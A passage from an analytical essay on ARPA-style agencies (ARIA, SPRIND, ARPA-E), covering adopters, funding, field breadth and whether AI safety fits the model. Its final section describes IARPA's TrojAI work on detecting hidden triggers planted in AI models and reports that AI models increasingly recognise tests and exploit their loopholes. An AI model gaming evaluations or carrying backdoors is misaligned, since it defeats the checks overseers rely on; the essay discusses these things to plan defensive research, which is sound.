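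An agency can also ask the likely user to pay part of the cost. A manager at an electricity company loses nothing by writing a friendly letter about a new battery, but has to defend a $1 million contribution to colleagues. Co-funding is therefore a better measure of interest than a survey. But it also favours ideas the company nearly wanted already. An agency that required co-funding at the start of every programme would lose the early, uncertain work that justifies having such an agency. It may be better to ask first for access to data or a place to test the prototype, and to ask for money once there are results.

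Borrowing staff from a user is harder when the user is outside government. An officer who has worked at DARPA returns to one of the armed services, and any of the services may benefit from what the officer learned. An engineer on loan from an electricity company returns to one firm among many, possibly with knowledge of its competitors' confidential plans. An agency can avoid some of this problem by borrowing people from regulators, public hospitals or standards bodies, which do not compete with the companies it funds. They also know why a product might fail to win approval, which its inventors often do not.

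Prizes work without a customer because the agency defines success itself. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, rewarded teams whose AI systems could find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software. Such software is free and thousands of organisations rely on it, so no single buyer was likely to pay for the research. The contest gave DARPA a common test and attracted some teams that would not normally work for the military. However, a prize rewards winning the contest, so it does not ensure that anyone will maintain the winning system afterwards.

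Staged competitions limit what an agency spends on ideas that don't work. In one example from Renaissance Philanthropy, SPRIND pays each team about €0.7 million in the first year, €1.5 million in the second and €2.5 million in the third, and drops teams along the way. If ten teams start, five continue to the second year and two reach the third, the total is:

(10 × 0.7) + (5 × 1.5) + (2 × 2.5) = €19.5 million

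Funding all ten for three years would cost €47 million. The saving depends on a test that can identify the better teams after a year. Such a test is easier to devise for a machine that captures carbon dioxide than for a treatment whose benefits take a decade to appear.

The closest substitute for the Pentagon's orders is a promise to buy the product if it works. European procurement law already allows versions of this, including an "innovation partnership" that covers both the development of a product and its later purchase. The promise has to be large when success is unlikely. If a company must spend D on development and has a chance p of success, it breaks even on average only if the profit from the promised order is at least:

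D ÷ p

With development costs of $50 million, the order must yield a profit of $100 million if the chance of success is 50%, and $1 billion if it is 5%. Jason Matheny thought that range of chances, from 5% to 50%, suited an ARPA-type agency. Advance purchase is therefore an expensive way to fund the riskiest research, but it combines well with an agency that pays for the early work directly. Once that work has raised the chance of success from 5% to 50%, the promised profit can be a tenth as large.

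An ARPA-type agency rarely has the budget or the legal power to make such promises alone. It needs a health service, a defence ministry or a grid operator to sign, and a legislature would have to pass Mowery's carbon taxes and efficiency standards. The agency's staff can supply the knowledge that a customer would bring, but the orders and the political protection have to come from elsewhere.

### ARIA: an agency without a client

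Britain set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) after an argument in Parliament about whether it needed a customer. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, came up with the idea, and the government promised the agency at least £800 million. In February 2021 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee backed the idea but called it "a brand in search of a product", according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers must set out remit of ‘high risk’ research funder* (2021). The MPs said that questions about the agency's remit, organisation and governance would be much easier to answer if it served a clear client, most likely a government department.

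The committee also wanted the agency to have no more than one or two central missions, according to *Cummings's UK ARPA vision is 'brand in search of a product'* (Dunton, 2021). Greg Clark, its chair, suggested possibilities including net zero emissions, disease outbreaks and national defence. Computer Weekly reported that the committee told the government to be ready to wait 10 to 15 years for the research to produce benefits.

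The committee had a practical reason to worry about focus. Clark's *A New Agency for Research and Invention* gives the planned UK research budget as £22 billion by 2024–25. ARIA's £800 million, spent evenly over four years, would be £200 million a year, or about 1% of that budget. An agency of that size could easily spread its money over too many subjects to make a difference to any of them.

Ministers did not accept the idea of a client. In the Commons debate of 23 March 2021 (Hansard, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, 2021), the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner said that the American agency clearly had a client and asked which department would be ARIA's. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, answered that he had called ARIA "inspired" by the American example and had not said it was modelled on it. His correction was fair, but it left open who would use ARIA's results.

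In the government's formal reply to the committee, the science minister, Amanda Solloway, defended ARIA's "open mission" but conceded that a clear focus was vital for each programme, Research Professional News reported. Policy experts continued to warn that the agency would struggle without a clearer purpose. In June 2021 MPs debated amendments on its mission and transparency and voted against them, the same outlet reported. The bill became law on 24 February 2022.

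Solloway's concession moved the choice of focus from Parliament to the agency's own staff. That is a reasonable answer to the committee's worry about subjects, because a DARPA manager also chooses a programme's topic. It is a weaker answer to the worry about clients, because a programme can have a precise technical goal and still produce something no one is willing to pay for, as some of DARPA's brain implant work did.

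The client department that the committee proposed would have given ARIA somebody to learn from, but it might not have solved this problem either. Britain's defence ministry buys far less than the Pentagon, so it could not have offered suppliers a market of the same size. An agency inside a ministry might also have filled up with short-term requests, as HSARPA did.

ARIA's staff narrow its remit by choosing "opportunity spaces", broad areas of research in which the agency then sets up a few programmes. One space covers ways to strengthen the innate immune system, the body's first defence against infection. It includes a £46 million programme, Sustained Viral Resilience, which aims to create medicines that give lasting protection against many respiratory viruses. Another space covers devices that connect to the brain and includes a £69 million programme, Precision Neurotechnologies, on interacting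 with particular brain circuits. ARIA also works outside health, for example on AI safety through its Safeguarded AI programme.

The National Health Service could be a public customer for the two health programmes, because it provides most of the country's health care. To win it as a customer, ARIA would need to know early what the service would pay for and what evidence medicines regulators would accept. ARIA's "activation partners", organisations that help to test or deploy results, do some of this work for its small staff. Renaissance Philanthropy judges that ARIA's methods for getting results adopted are still maturing, and sees a risk that the agency's work will fragment unless it sets firm rules about what it will not fund.

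ARIA has unusual freedom to decide such rules. Ministers cannot direct its individual funding decisions, and it is exempt from some procurement rules and from the UK's freedom of information law. The last exemption spares a small staff a lot of paperwork, but it makes the agency harder to judge from outside. A military customer could decline to buy a DARPA prototype it disliked, but ARIA has no regular customer, so the public depends more on Parliament and on what the agency chooses to publish.

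ARIA's record is still short. It became a legal body in January 2023, its first programme directors arrived from October of that year, and it developed and launched its first programmes in 2023 and 2024. Renaissance Philanthropy puts the budget at £220 million a year, rising to £400 million by 2029–30. The increase shows that an agency without a client can win support from the finance ministry, at least while it is new, but it isn't evidence about the research. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the group of MPs that now oversees science, held its first session with ARIA's chair and chief executive in September 2025, according to the transcript, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025).

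### SPRIND: investors in place of a customer

Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, also works across sectors, but it relies more on private investors. A federal innovation commission recommended it in mid-2019, and the government founded it that December as a state-owned limited company. This legal form was supposed to let it act more freely, but public pay rules limited the salaries it could offer and ministries had to approve some of its decisions, which slowed it down.

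The SPRIND Freedom Act loosened these limits at the end of 2023. It gave the agency more freedom over hiring, pay and investment, and more flexibility to budget over several years. SPRIND was four years old by then, so its early results reflect the old restrictions as much as its lack of a fixed sector. This history suggests that whether an agency is broad or focused may matter less at first than whether it can hire people and sign contracts.

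SPRIND runs staged competitions and can buy shares in companies that grow out of them. European state-aid rules limit how much governments may subsidise individual firms, so when SPRIND takes shares it requires other investors to put in money too. It may keep part of any profit to reinvest. Inventors usually keep their patents, while the government receives a free licence to use the technology.

The outside investors do part of a customer's job. They risk their own money, so their willingness to invest is some evidence that a market exists, and they may know how to reach it in sectors where SPRIND's staff have never worked. This arrangement suits an agency with no fixed sector, but it favours inventions that can make a company valuable within an investor's time horizon.

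SPRIND's competition for antiviral drugs that would work against many kinds of virus, whose winners it announced in 2024, shows the difficulty. Such a drug would be most valuable in a pandemic, which might not come for decades, so private investors may undervalue it. Governments would be the natural buyers of a stockpile, and a promise from health ministries to buy the drug would probably help it more than another round of venture capital.

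Another SPRIND competition is on removing carbon dioxide from the air and binding it into products. These products have a more ordinary market if they are cheap enough to sell. If they are not, the competition's success depends on carbon prices, which SPRIND does not set. In both cases SPRIND can support the winners after the competition ends, but others will decide whether the technology spreads.

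### What the Dutch benchmark adds

Renaissance Philanthropy concludes that the ARPA model is a way of operating that a government can apply in one sector or several. This contradicts the claim that an agency must have one customer, but Renaissance Philanthropy agrees with Mowery that adoption needs planning from the start.

According to the same comparison, managers of a cross-sector agency are likely to go wrong by assuming that all results reach users in the same way, even if they run every programme well. A team might finish a hospital device with the kind of prototype demonstration that would satisfy an air force, only to find that insurers want two years of patient data. Renaissance Philanthropy recommends common procedures for running programmes, but separate plans and specialist support for each route to adoption. It suggests testing an agency's design before it opens on imaginary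 programmes, such as one that ends in a government purchase, one that ends in a private market and one that depends on a regulator. For each, planners should identify who would decide on adoption, then work out what evidence those people would need and which staff could produce it.

This is good advice, and it turns the customer argument into a rule that a broad agency can follow. Each programme needs a likely adopter and a way to learn what that adopter requires, but different programmes can have different adopters. But every extra route to adoption needs people who understand it, and a small agency can employ only so many of them.

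The advice rests on weaker evidence than its confident tone suggests. Renaissance Philanthropy studied laws, official guidance, budgets and earlier evaluations, and interviewed insiders and former staff, who may be inclined to think well of the model. It compared how the agencies operate, not how well their programmes performed. It did not count how many programmes with and without an early buyer led to anything in use, so its statement that involving buyers is "a strong predictor of transition success" is an informed opinion. It also warns that the agencies' staff and budget figures are not fully comparable, and that secrecy limits what anyone can say about IARPA.

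It is too early to tell whether ARIA or SPRIND will get more or less of their work adopted than agencies that work in one sector. On the MPs' timescale of 10 to 15 years, a verdict on ARIA should wait until at least 2033. SPRIND has had its current freedoms for less than three years. It is also not yet clear whether opportunity spaces keep ARIA focused, because the test will come when a director proposes something attractive outside them.

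Some evidence should arrive sooner. If ARIA's first programmes last three to five years, as those of similar agencies do, the ones launched in 2024 will end between 2027 and 2029. Outsiders could then check whether each programme had named a likely adopter at the start, whether that organisation had supplied data, test sites or money, and whether it paid for the next stage once ARIA's funding stopped. The same check on ARPA-E's projects would allow comparison with an agency that works in one sector but has no single customer.

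## How many fields an agency of a given size can cover

ARIA and SPRIND are allowed to fund almost any field, but neither has the money to work in all of them at once. A small agency that enters many fields will have only one or two people who understand each one. If it stays in a single field, all its programmes can fail if that field turns out to be a dead end. The right number of fields therefore depends on how many programmes the agency can run as well as on its mission.

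### What an agency gains from more fields

One possible gain from covering many fields is that methods spread between them. John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt both managed programmes at DARPA. In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), they write that some of the most exciting results in its Defense Sciences Office came from bringing together people who would normally never meet, such as computer scientists, anthropologists and military operators. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2015 study by P. Colatat, which found that MIT researchers with DARPA funding were more likely to form new collaborations than those with funding from other agencies.

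This is evidence that DARPA is good at introducing people. But the mixing can happen inside a single programme, as it did with stealth aircraft. Having many separate programmes helps only if what one manager learns reaches another. Azoulay and colleagues write that managers' short terms make each programme "an isolated endeavor". They worry about accountability, but isolation also makes it harder for lessons to spread.

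Working in several fields also protects an agency against choosing a bad one. Suppose that any field has a 50% chance of being ready for a breakthrough. In a field that is ready, each programme has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. In a field that is not, every programme fails. An agency that runs 15 programmes can then expect 1.5 successes on average, however it spreads them. If it divides them equally among F fields, the chance of at least one success is:

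1 − (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^(15 ÷ F))^F

This comes to 48% with one field, 71% with three, 75% with five and 79% with fifteen. Most of the protection comes from the first three fields, so spreading risk is a good reason to cover more than one field but not to add a fifteenth.

A broad agency can also leave a field that isn't ready, because it has others to move to. But with fewer programmes in each field, it is harder to tell which fields aren't ready. In the same example, 15 failed programmes in one field would lower the chance that the field was ready from 50% to 3%. Three failures would lower it only to 34%, and one failure to 44%. An agency with one programme in each of 15 fields would therefore have almost no evidence about which fields to leave.

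### What more fields cost

The most obvious problem with covering many fields is that an agency has less expertise in each. ARPA-E relies on colleagues to challenge a new manager's pitch on its technical merits, which they can do only if they know something about the subject. In an agency of physicists, a biologist's colleagues will ask general questions about cost and timing but few about whether the experiment can work. An agency's leaders are also more likely to hire the wrong person in a field they don't know.

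Breadth also weakens an agency's ties to researchers. Researchers have less reason to share unfinished work with an agency that funds their field once and then not again for years. A focused agency can replace a departing manager with someone its other managers already know from conferences and workshops.

A broad agency could reduce these problems by hiring people who can move between fields, but such people are rare. Paschkewitz and Patt recall that finding these "lateral thinkers" was among the hardest parts of recruiting for DARPA, because universities and companies both reward specialists.

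Adam Russell doubts that specialists are what an ARPA-type agency needs most. He is an anthropologist who managed programmes at IARPA and DARPA, and in May 2022 the health secretary put him in temporary charge of the new ARPA-H. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, also in Issues in Science and Technology (2023), he predicts that agencies will do better if they recruit "aliens", people who have left their own discipline out of curiosity or dissatisfaction. He thinks experts often overestimate how far their competence reaches. If he is right, a broad agency loses less by having few specialists. But newcomers still have to learn the field from somebody, which is easier if that person works in the same office.

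### Programmes per field

Figures from Azoulay and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many fields an agency can cover. In 2018 ARPA-E had about 15 programme managers on three-year terms, and each typically created one programme. Their example of a programme is one that gives ten teams $3 million each, or $30 million in all. For an agency in a steady state, this means:

new programmes a year = 15 ÷ 3 = 5

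cost a year = 5 × $30 million = $150 million

If the agency spread its programmes evenly over six fields, it would start 0.83 programmes a year in each, or one about every 14 months.

This simple estimate is lower than ARPA-E's real budget. Azoulay and colleagues describe DARPA's budget, then about $3 billion, as an order of magnitude larger than ARPA-E's, which implies around $300 million for ARPA-E. The estimate leaves out staff costs, open calls for ideas on any energy technology, follow-on awards under SCALEUP and the money managers add to projects that go well. The $30 million figure is also only an illustration, and many programmes may cost more. But most of this extra spending makes programmes bigger or longer without letting the agency enter more fields, because each new programme still takes up most of a manager's term.

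The table repeats the calculation for DARPA's roughly 100 managers and for an imaginary agency with $50 million a year.

| Agency | Managers | Cost of programmes a year | New programmes a year | New programmes a year in each of six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E, simplified | 15 | $150 million | 5 | 0.83 |
| DARPA, same assumptions | 100 | $1 billion | 33 | 5.6 |
| Small agency | 5 | $50 million | 1.7 | 0.28 |

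DARPA spends about three times what these assumptions imply, so its managers must either run larger programmes than ARPA-E's or run more than one each. Joshua Elliott, for example, ran several. Some managers stay for five years, which would reduce the number of new managers to about 20 a year.

DARPA divides its managers among six offices, so on these assumptions each office starts between five and six programmes a year, about as many as the whole of ARPA-E. The head of a DARPA office therefore has roughly as many new ideas to judge as ARPA-E's deputy director. This helps explain how DARPA can cover so many fields without requiring one person to understand them all.

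If the small agency covered six fields, it would start a programme in each only once every 3.6 years, which is longer than a manager's term. With five managers, it would always have at least one field that nobody on its staff was working on. Researchers who finished a three-year project might find that the manager who understood their work had left and that no new programme was planned. To give each field as much attention as ARPA-E does in the example, the small agency could cover only two fields.

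The agency could instead start five cheaper programmes a year, at $10 million each, but it would need 15 managers to design them. Russell notes that an ARPA can have as many as five support staff for each manager, so the agency might employ 90 people. If each cost $200,000 a year, they would use up $18 million, more than a third of the budget. Each programme could also fund only three teams of the size Azoulay and colleagues describe, which would leave its manager little room to drop one and back the others.

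Programme costs therefore matter as much as the total budget. Even if ARIA had no other expenses, its annual budget would pay for only three to five new programmes the size of its two health programmes. That is enough for a handful of fields, but not for a lasting presence in ten or fifteen.

### What drug companies gained from variety

These sums give the number of programmes in each field, but they don't show whether a programme does better when the same organisation also works on other things. Drug companies provide some evidence, because they run many research programmes and record what each one costs. Henderson and Cockburn (1996), in *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers*, used companies' internal data to study what makes drug discovery productive.

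*Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003) describes Henderson and Cockburn's study of ten American and European companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The study used up to 30 years of data. Henderson and Cockburn defined a research programme as a company's work on one condition, such as depression or anxiety, and measured its output by the number of important patents filed. They measured scale by research spending, both for the programme and for the whole company, and scope by the number of programmes on which a company spent at least $500,000 a year on average.

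They also measured how concentrated the spending was, using a Herfindahl index. This adds up the squares of each programme's share of the money:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if a single programme gets everything and 1 ÷ n if n programmes get equal shares. A company with six equal programmes would score 0.17.

Henderson and Cockburn found that spending more on a programme did not raise the number of patents it produced, but programmes filed more patents in companies that spent more on research overall. Programmes also did better in companies with varied portfolios. This was partly because knowledge spread between related programmes, both inside a company and between rivals. They concluded that large research efforts were more productive partly because variety helped them use this knowledge.

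The finding about variety is firmer than the one about size. An earlier version of the paper, *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1993), found no increasing returns to scale for either companies or programmes, but it did report benefits from sharing fixed costs and from using knowledge across programmes.

Their 2001 follow-up study looked at drugs that had entered human trials, using data from the same ten companies. A drug was more likely to reach an application for approval if its developer had a wider range of programmes, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for permanent differences between companies. A few well-run companies may simply have had both broad portfolios and good results.

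Danzon and colleagues point out other weaknesses in this evidence. The ten companies appear to be mostly large, and much of the variation came from changes within each company over the decades. Companies grew more complex while drug research was changing, so it is hard to separate the effect of breadth from that of time. The data end in 1990, before biotechnology had transformed the industry.

Their own study followed more than 1,900 drugs from over 900 firms between 1988 and 2000. Firms with more overall experience did better in the later trials, which test whether a drug works, although the benefit shrank as experience grew. There was some evidence that drugs did better in mid-stage trials, which use small groups of patients, when their developers had focused experience. Varied experience may therefore help more in finding drugs, since an idea from one disease can suggest a treatment for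 another, than in testing them, which requires detailed knowledge of one disease.

An ARPA-type agency works closer to the search than to the trials, so the 1996 result is more relevant. But that result supports breadth only across related fields, because all of the companies' programmes were in health and knowledge spread within a company between programmes on related diseases. The companies were more like ARPA-E, with its battery and semiconductor programmes, than like an agency that funds both vaccines and cement.

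Companies also have better ways to spread knowledge. Their scientists may work in one building for twenty years, and the company profits if one team helps another. An agency's performers belong to different institutions and may compete with one another, while the managers who could connect them leave after a few years. Patents are also a narrower goal than most agencies have. So although the companies show that variety can help research, an agency should expect a smaller benefit unless it works hard to connect its programmes.

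A narrow organisation may be able to gain some of the advantages of a broad one through partnerships. Danzon and colleagues found that drugs developed through alliances were more likely to succeed in the later trials, particularly when the partner that licensed the drug was large. Paschkewitz and Patt report that the share of top-selling drugs developed outside the big companies rose from 15% to 80% in 20 years. Knowledge and products evidently often move between companies, and an agency with one field could likewise share a programme with an agency in another.

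Breadth can also go too far. Laursen and Salter (2005) studied a large sample of manufacturing firms and found that those which searched more widely and deeply for outside ideas were more innovative up to a point, after which more searching was associated with worse results. The study measured how firms used outside sources, so it doesn't show how many fields an agency should fund, but it is a reason to doubt that the benefits of variety continue indefinitely.

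### One broad agency or several narrow ones

Suppose a government has $150 million a year for six fields. It could create one agency with 15 managers, or six agencies with $25 million and two or three managers each. Either way, each field would get 0.83 new programmes a year. Splitting the agency would not by itself add expertise in any field, because expertise depends on the field's funding and number of managers.

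The single agency's main advantage is that it can move money between fields. If four of the six fields turn out to be dead ends, its director can put $75 million a year into each of the other two. Six separate agencies would together keep spending $100 million a year on the dead ends until the legislature intervened. The single agency also needs only one set of lawyers and contract officers.

Each of the separate agencies would have a director who knew its field and could give it their full attention. The agencies might also raise more money in total. ARPA-E had a sponsor in the Senate who cared about energy, and a general agency might not have found one. The comparison with a fixed $150 million is therefore unfair to narrow agencies in a country whose legislature divides money by sector, as the US Congress does.

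A large agency can get some of both advantages by having specialised offices under a director who can shift money between them, as DARPA does. An agency with five managers is too small to divide, so it has to choose between covering one or two fields properly and covering more of them intermittently.

### Whether the United States needs more ARPAs

Paschkewitz and Patt doubt that more agencies of either kind would fix the main weakness in American innovation. They criticise what they call "ARPAs for everything" and argue that the country's real strength is its "diffusion capacity", the ability to adopt and spread new technologies. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who describes how the United States in the late 1800s was slower to invent than Europe's great powers but much better at putting inventions to use, and grew very quickly as a result.

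They think poor incentives now waste this strength. Universities reward publications more than useful results. Venture capitalists want very high returns within five to ten years, which suits software and biotechnology better than energy hardware. Most large companies have closed the laboratories that once matched new technology to business needs, and they prefer research that brings in revenue within three years. A firm that wants to build its first factory may be too expensive for venture capitalists and too risky for a bank.

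Some of the remedies Paschkewitz and Patt propose involve research, but of a kind that ARPA-type agencies seldom do. They admire the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body that studied subjects such as the shape of wings in the 1920s and 1930s. It gave aircraft engineers blueprints, data tables and test results they could use directly, and left companies to design the aircraft. Paschkewitz and Patt want similar bodies for materials, computing, biology and clean energy. They would also pay academics to spend a year in industry and people in industry to spend a year in academia, commit in advance to buying some products, and favour modular technologies, whose parts many companies can use and improve.

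ARPA-E's first start-ups were better at inventing than at selling, which fits Paschkewitz and Patt's diagnosis. However, a country can be short of both inventions and ways to spread them. Their case against new agencies depends on whether another $100 million would achieve more if the government spent it on diffusion instead of an ARPA, and they do not estimate this.

Issues in Science and Technology published three replies under the title *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity*. In one, the chief technology officer of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argued that ARPAs are unusually well placed to help technology spread because they work between curiosity-driven research and product development. The officer thought the existing ARPAs were too closely tied to their parent departments' missions, and proposed one for "critical emerging technologies", including semiconductors,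 quantum technology, telecommunications, AI and biotechnology, that would serve American competitiveness in general. The officer suggested that the government could create a new agency in the Department of Commerce, give the task to the National Science Foundation or widen the missions of the existing ARPAs.

Such an agency would be affordable. On the earlier assumptions, starting one programme a year in each of those five fields would take 15 managers and $150 million. But the agency would have difficulty choosing between fields. DARPA's director can ask whether a quantum sensor or a vaccine would do more for the armed forces, while a director whose goal is "competitiveness" would find them much harder to compare. The agency would also have no obvious user for either technology.

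The chief executive of Speculative Technologies, a private organisation modelled on DARPA, replied that ARPAs can work on diffusion if their managers choose to, and pointed out that Sematech, which Paschkewitz and Patt hold up as a model, was itself a DARPA project. Managers can pay attention to manufacturing or work with large companies, and both ARPA-E and DARPA employ people to help results reach users. But the chief executive thought government ARPAs had accumulated too many rules on contracts and applications, and suggested that private ones might adapt better. Speculative Technologies would benefit if funders agreed, though the complaint about rules matches what happened to HSARPA and, in its early years, to SPRIND.

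A senior vice-president at Columbia University who runs its technology transfer office replied that the essay's proposals were excellent but insufficient. Bringing new materials and hardware to market takes a lot of money and many years, and inventors need help at every stage, from patents and prototyping equipment to the terms of a start-up's first deal. The reply also called the essay's view of universities outdated, because many now offer grants, training and introductions to investors.

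Nobody in this exchange defended an agency that ends its involvement once it has handed over a prototype. Staying involved adds to the work each field requires. A manager who has to think about factories and finance as well as the science has less time to start something new, and the staff who help with such work can know only so many industries. The earlier estimates of how many fields an agency can cover are therefore closer to an upper limit.

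### How an agency could find out

Russell had to turn ARPA-H from an idea into an agency, and he was surprised by how little anyone knew about what makes the model work. He argues that there are too few ARPAs for a proper sample, so the confident advice of former directors and scholars consists of untested predictions. Some of the advice conflicts, such as to look constantly for new opportunities and to "maintain focus at all times". Another prediction is that an agency needs a portfolio large enough for "many shots on goal" in different sectors.

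Even with more data, the effect of breadth would be hard to detect. Russell reports an unofficial consensus that between 5% and 30% of an ARPA's programmes should succeed. Suppose that broad agencies succeed 20% of the time and narrow ones 10%, and that a researcher compares 50 programmes of each kind. The expected gap is 10 percentage points, but the standard error of that gap is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50) = 0.07

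Chance alone would often move the result by 7 points in either direction, so the researcher could easily miss a real doubling of the success rate. At five programmes a year, reaching fifty would take ten years. Agencies also differ in their budgets, users and independence, so even a clear gap between them might not be due to breadth.

Russell wants agencies to learn more from each programme through what he calls "intelligible failure". He distinguishes technical failures, in which a well-chosen experiment does not work, from mistakes such as careless management. An agency that never has technical failures may be making the mistake of playing safe. He suggests that managers predict their programmes' chances of success, and that the agency examine afterwards what went right and wrong.

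This would give a broad agency a direct way to check whether it has entered too many fields. Its leaders could record a forecast for every programme and major milestone and compare the results by field. If events with a forecast of 30% happened about 30% of the time in materials science but hardly ever in biology, they would have good reason to doubt their judgement in biology. They could then hire more biologists or leave the field. Milestones would provide evidence much sooner than finished technologies, but those within one programme tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of milestones from separate programmes.

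The obstacle is political. Russell notes that ARPAs have few career officials to defend them and that records of failure invite criticism, so agencies are more comfortable not collecting them. A legislature that wanted this information would have to accept in advance that a director who gives each of ten programmes a 20% chance of success expects about eight to fail.

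## Whether AI safety is a field, a sector or a mission

An agency that funded only AI safety research would need experts in several fields, and its results would matter in every sector that uses AI, so it would be broader than it looks. It could still have one mission if its founders said which harms to put first. Much of the research meets the three conditions for the ARPA model. The main difficulties are that outside researchers struggle to get access to the most capable systems, and that those systems change a great deal during a three-year programme.

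### Fields, sectors and users

Most AI safety research involves machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples, but some uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Other researchers work on computer security, on the chips and data centres that run AI models, or on human behaviour, such as whether doctors notice when a model gives bad advice. AI safety therefore covers several fields, since a chip designer could not judge a proposal for a study of doctors.

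Even machine learning may be too broad for one manager to know well. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, looked for "trojans", hidden changes that make an AI model misbehave when it meets a trigger such as a particular phrase. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that methods developed for image models often failed on language models, and that switching took teams a lot of extra work.

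An agency with five managers can cover only one or two fields properly, so it could be too broad for its size even if it funded only AI safety.

AI developers form a sector in the ordinary sense, since they compete for similar customers and investors and increasingly face similar rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve of them published or updated safety plans for their most advanced models in 2025. But at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, and those systems do work in other fields, including health care, education and science.

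Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that agencies that already deal with one sector are better placed to handle AI's effects there, while a dedicated body should handle the risks of the most advanced models, which change too quickly for most of government to follow. This division makes sense because a flaw in a general-purpose model can affect hospitals and banks at the same time, and neither a health agency nor a banking regulator can repair the model. The dedicated body would still have to learn from those agencies how models fail in everyday use.

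The users of AI safety research include developers, the organisations that deploy their models, regulators and security agencies. They would want different things even from the same test of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. A developer about to release a model needs the test to be quick. A regulator needs one that the developer cannot pass just by training the model on the questions. A security agency may want to keep the results secret because they show which attacks work. A hospital using the model may care much more about how often it misreads patients' notes.

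Developers are probably the most important users, because only they can change how they train the largest models. This is awkward for a public agency. DARPA's main user wants better weapons than its enemies have, but developers may not want an agency to discover that their products are dangerous.

### One mission or several

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as changes in the labour market. Technical safety research mostly deals with misuse and malfunctions. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts, to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop what AI systems do.

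The best reason to treat all this as one mission is that the same research often helps with several problems. TrojAI's researchers set out to find sabotage, but they learned that ordinary models develop similar weaknesses without it. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Some of the methods for finding sabotage could therefore also help find and fix ordinary flaws. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) makes a similar point about robustness, which is a model's ability to perform acceptably on unusual inputs. A more robust model is less likely to cause an accident in a new situation and harder to trick into helping someone design a biological weapon.

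But the aims can conflict. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) lets outside researchers study how it might escape control, but also lets criminals try to remove its safeguards. The aims also compete for money. Money spent trying to make a model forget dangerous facts about biology does not protect a patient from a medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose.

A director would find it hard to rank programmes across these aims. The obvious common measure is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that one programme would reliably prevent 100 deaths a year from medical errors. Another would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 10,000, which also prevents 100 deaths a year on average:

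1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

The second programme is ten times better than the first if the true reduction is one in 1,000, and ten times worse if it is one in 100,000. Researchers can count medical errors, but they have no record of AI disasters from which to estimate the second programme's effect. A climate agency could more easily compare cattle feed with batteries, because it could measure the greenhouse gases.

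Founders can reduce this problem by giving the agency a specific aim. Delaney and colleagues define safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. An agency with that aim would leave most everyday errors to companies and sector agencies, unless studying them helped to prevent something worse. It would have one mission in much the same sense as ARPA-E does. A charter that only said "make AI safe" would let every new director choose a different priority, much as HSARPA's under secretaries did.

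### A target that a team can pass or fail

Azoulay and colleagues' condition about measurable goals rules out "understand neural networks" as a programme goal, just as it rules out "understand the brain". A neural network is the mass of simple calculations inside a modern AI model. Researchers can read every number in it and still be unable to explain what it does.

However, Azoulay and colleagues accept that ARPA-type agencies may do basic science when a technology requires it, as long as understanding is not the goal in itself. An agency could therefore fund much of the same research on neural networks to meet a target such as this:

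*Examine 600 language models that the team has never seen, 300 of which contain a hidden trigger. Identify at least 270 of the 300 sabotaged models, and wrongly flag none of the clean ones.*

The limit on false alarms is strict because most models that a buyer checks will presumably be clean. If one model in 1,000 contains a trojan, a detector that catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean models will raise about 11 alarms for every 1,000 models, and on average fewer than one of them will be real. The test needs hundreds of clean models to rule out such a detector. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through 300 clean models without a false alarm is:

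0.99^300 = 5%

With only 50 clean models, it would have a 61% chance.

IARPA tested TrojAI's detectors in roughly this way, on models that the research teams could not see. One of its main measures was the probability that a detector would give a randomly chosen sabotaged model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. Evaluators then tried them on 12 sabotaged models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar change in an earlier round on question-answering models typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score on one kind of trojan does not guarantee success on another, and an attacker can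 choose a kind that the test left out.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. ARPA-E's price target for grid storage did not have this problem, because a battery costs the same whether or not anyone is testing it. To address the problem, an AI safety programme needs independent testers who keep changing the test and look for ways to make the winning method fail. This is expensive but not new, since IARPA already pays for a lot of independent testing.

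A developer could catch every planted trigger and still not know how much safer its model was overall, because there is no agreed way to combine the results of different tests. Like brain research, AI safety has measurable parts, but its overall goal is much harder to measure than the price of a battery.

### Which research is young and neglected

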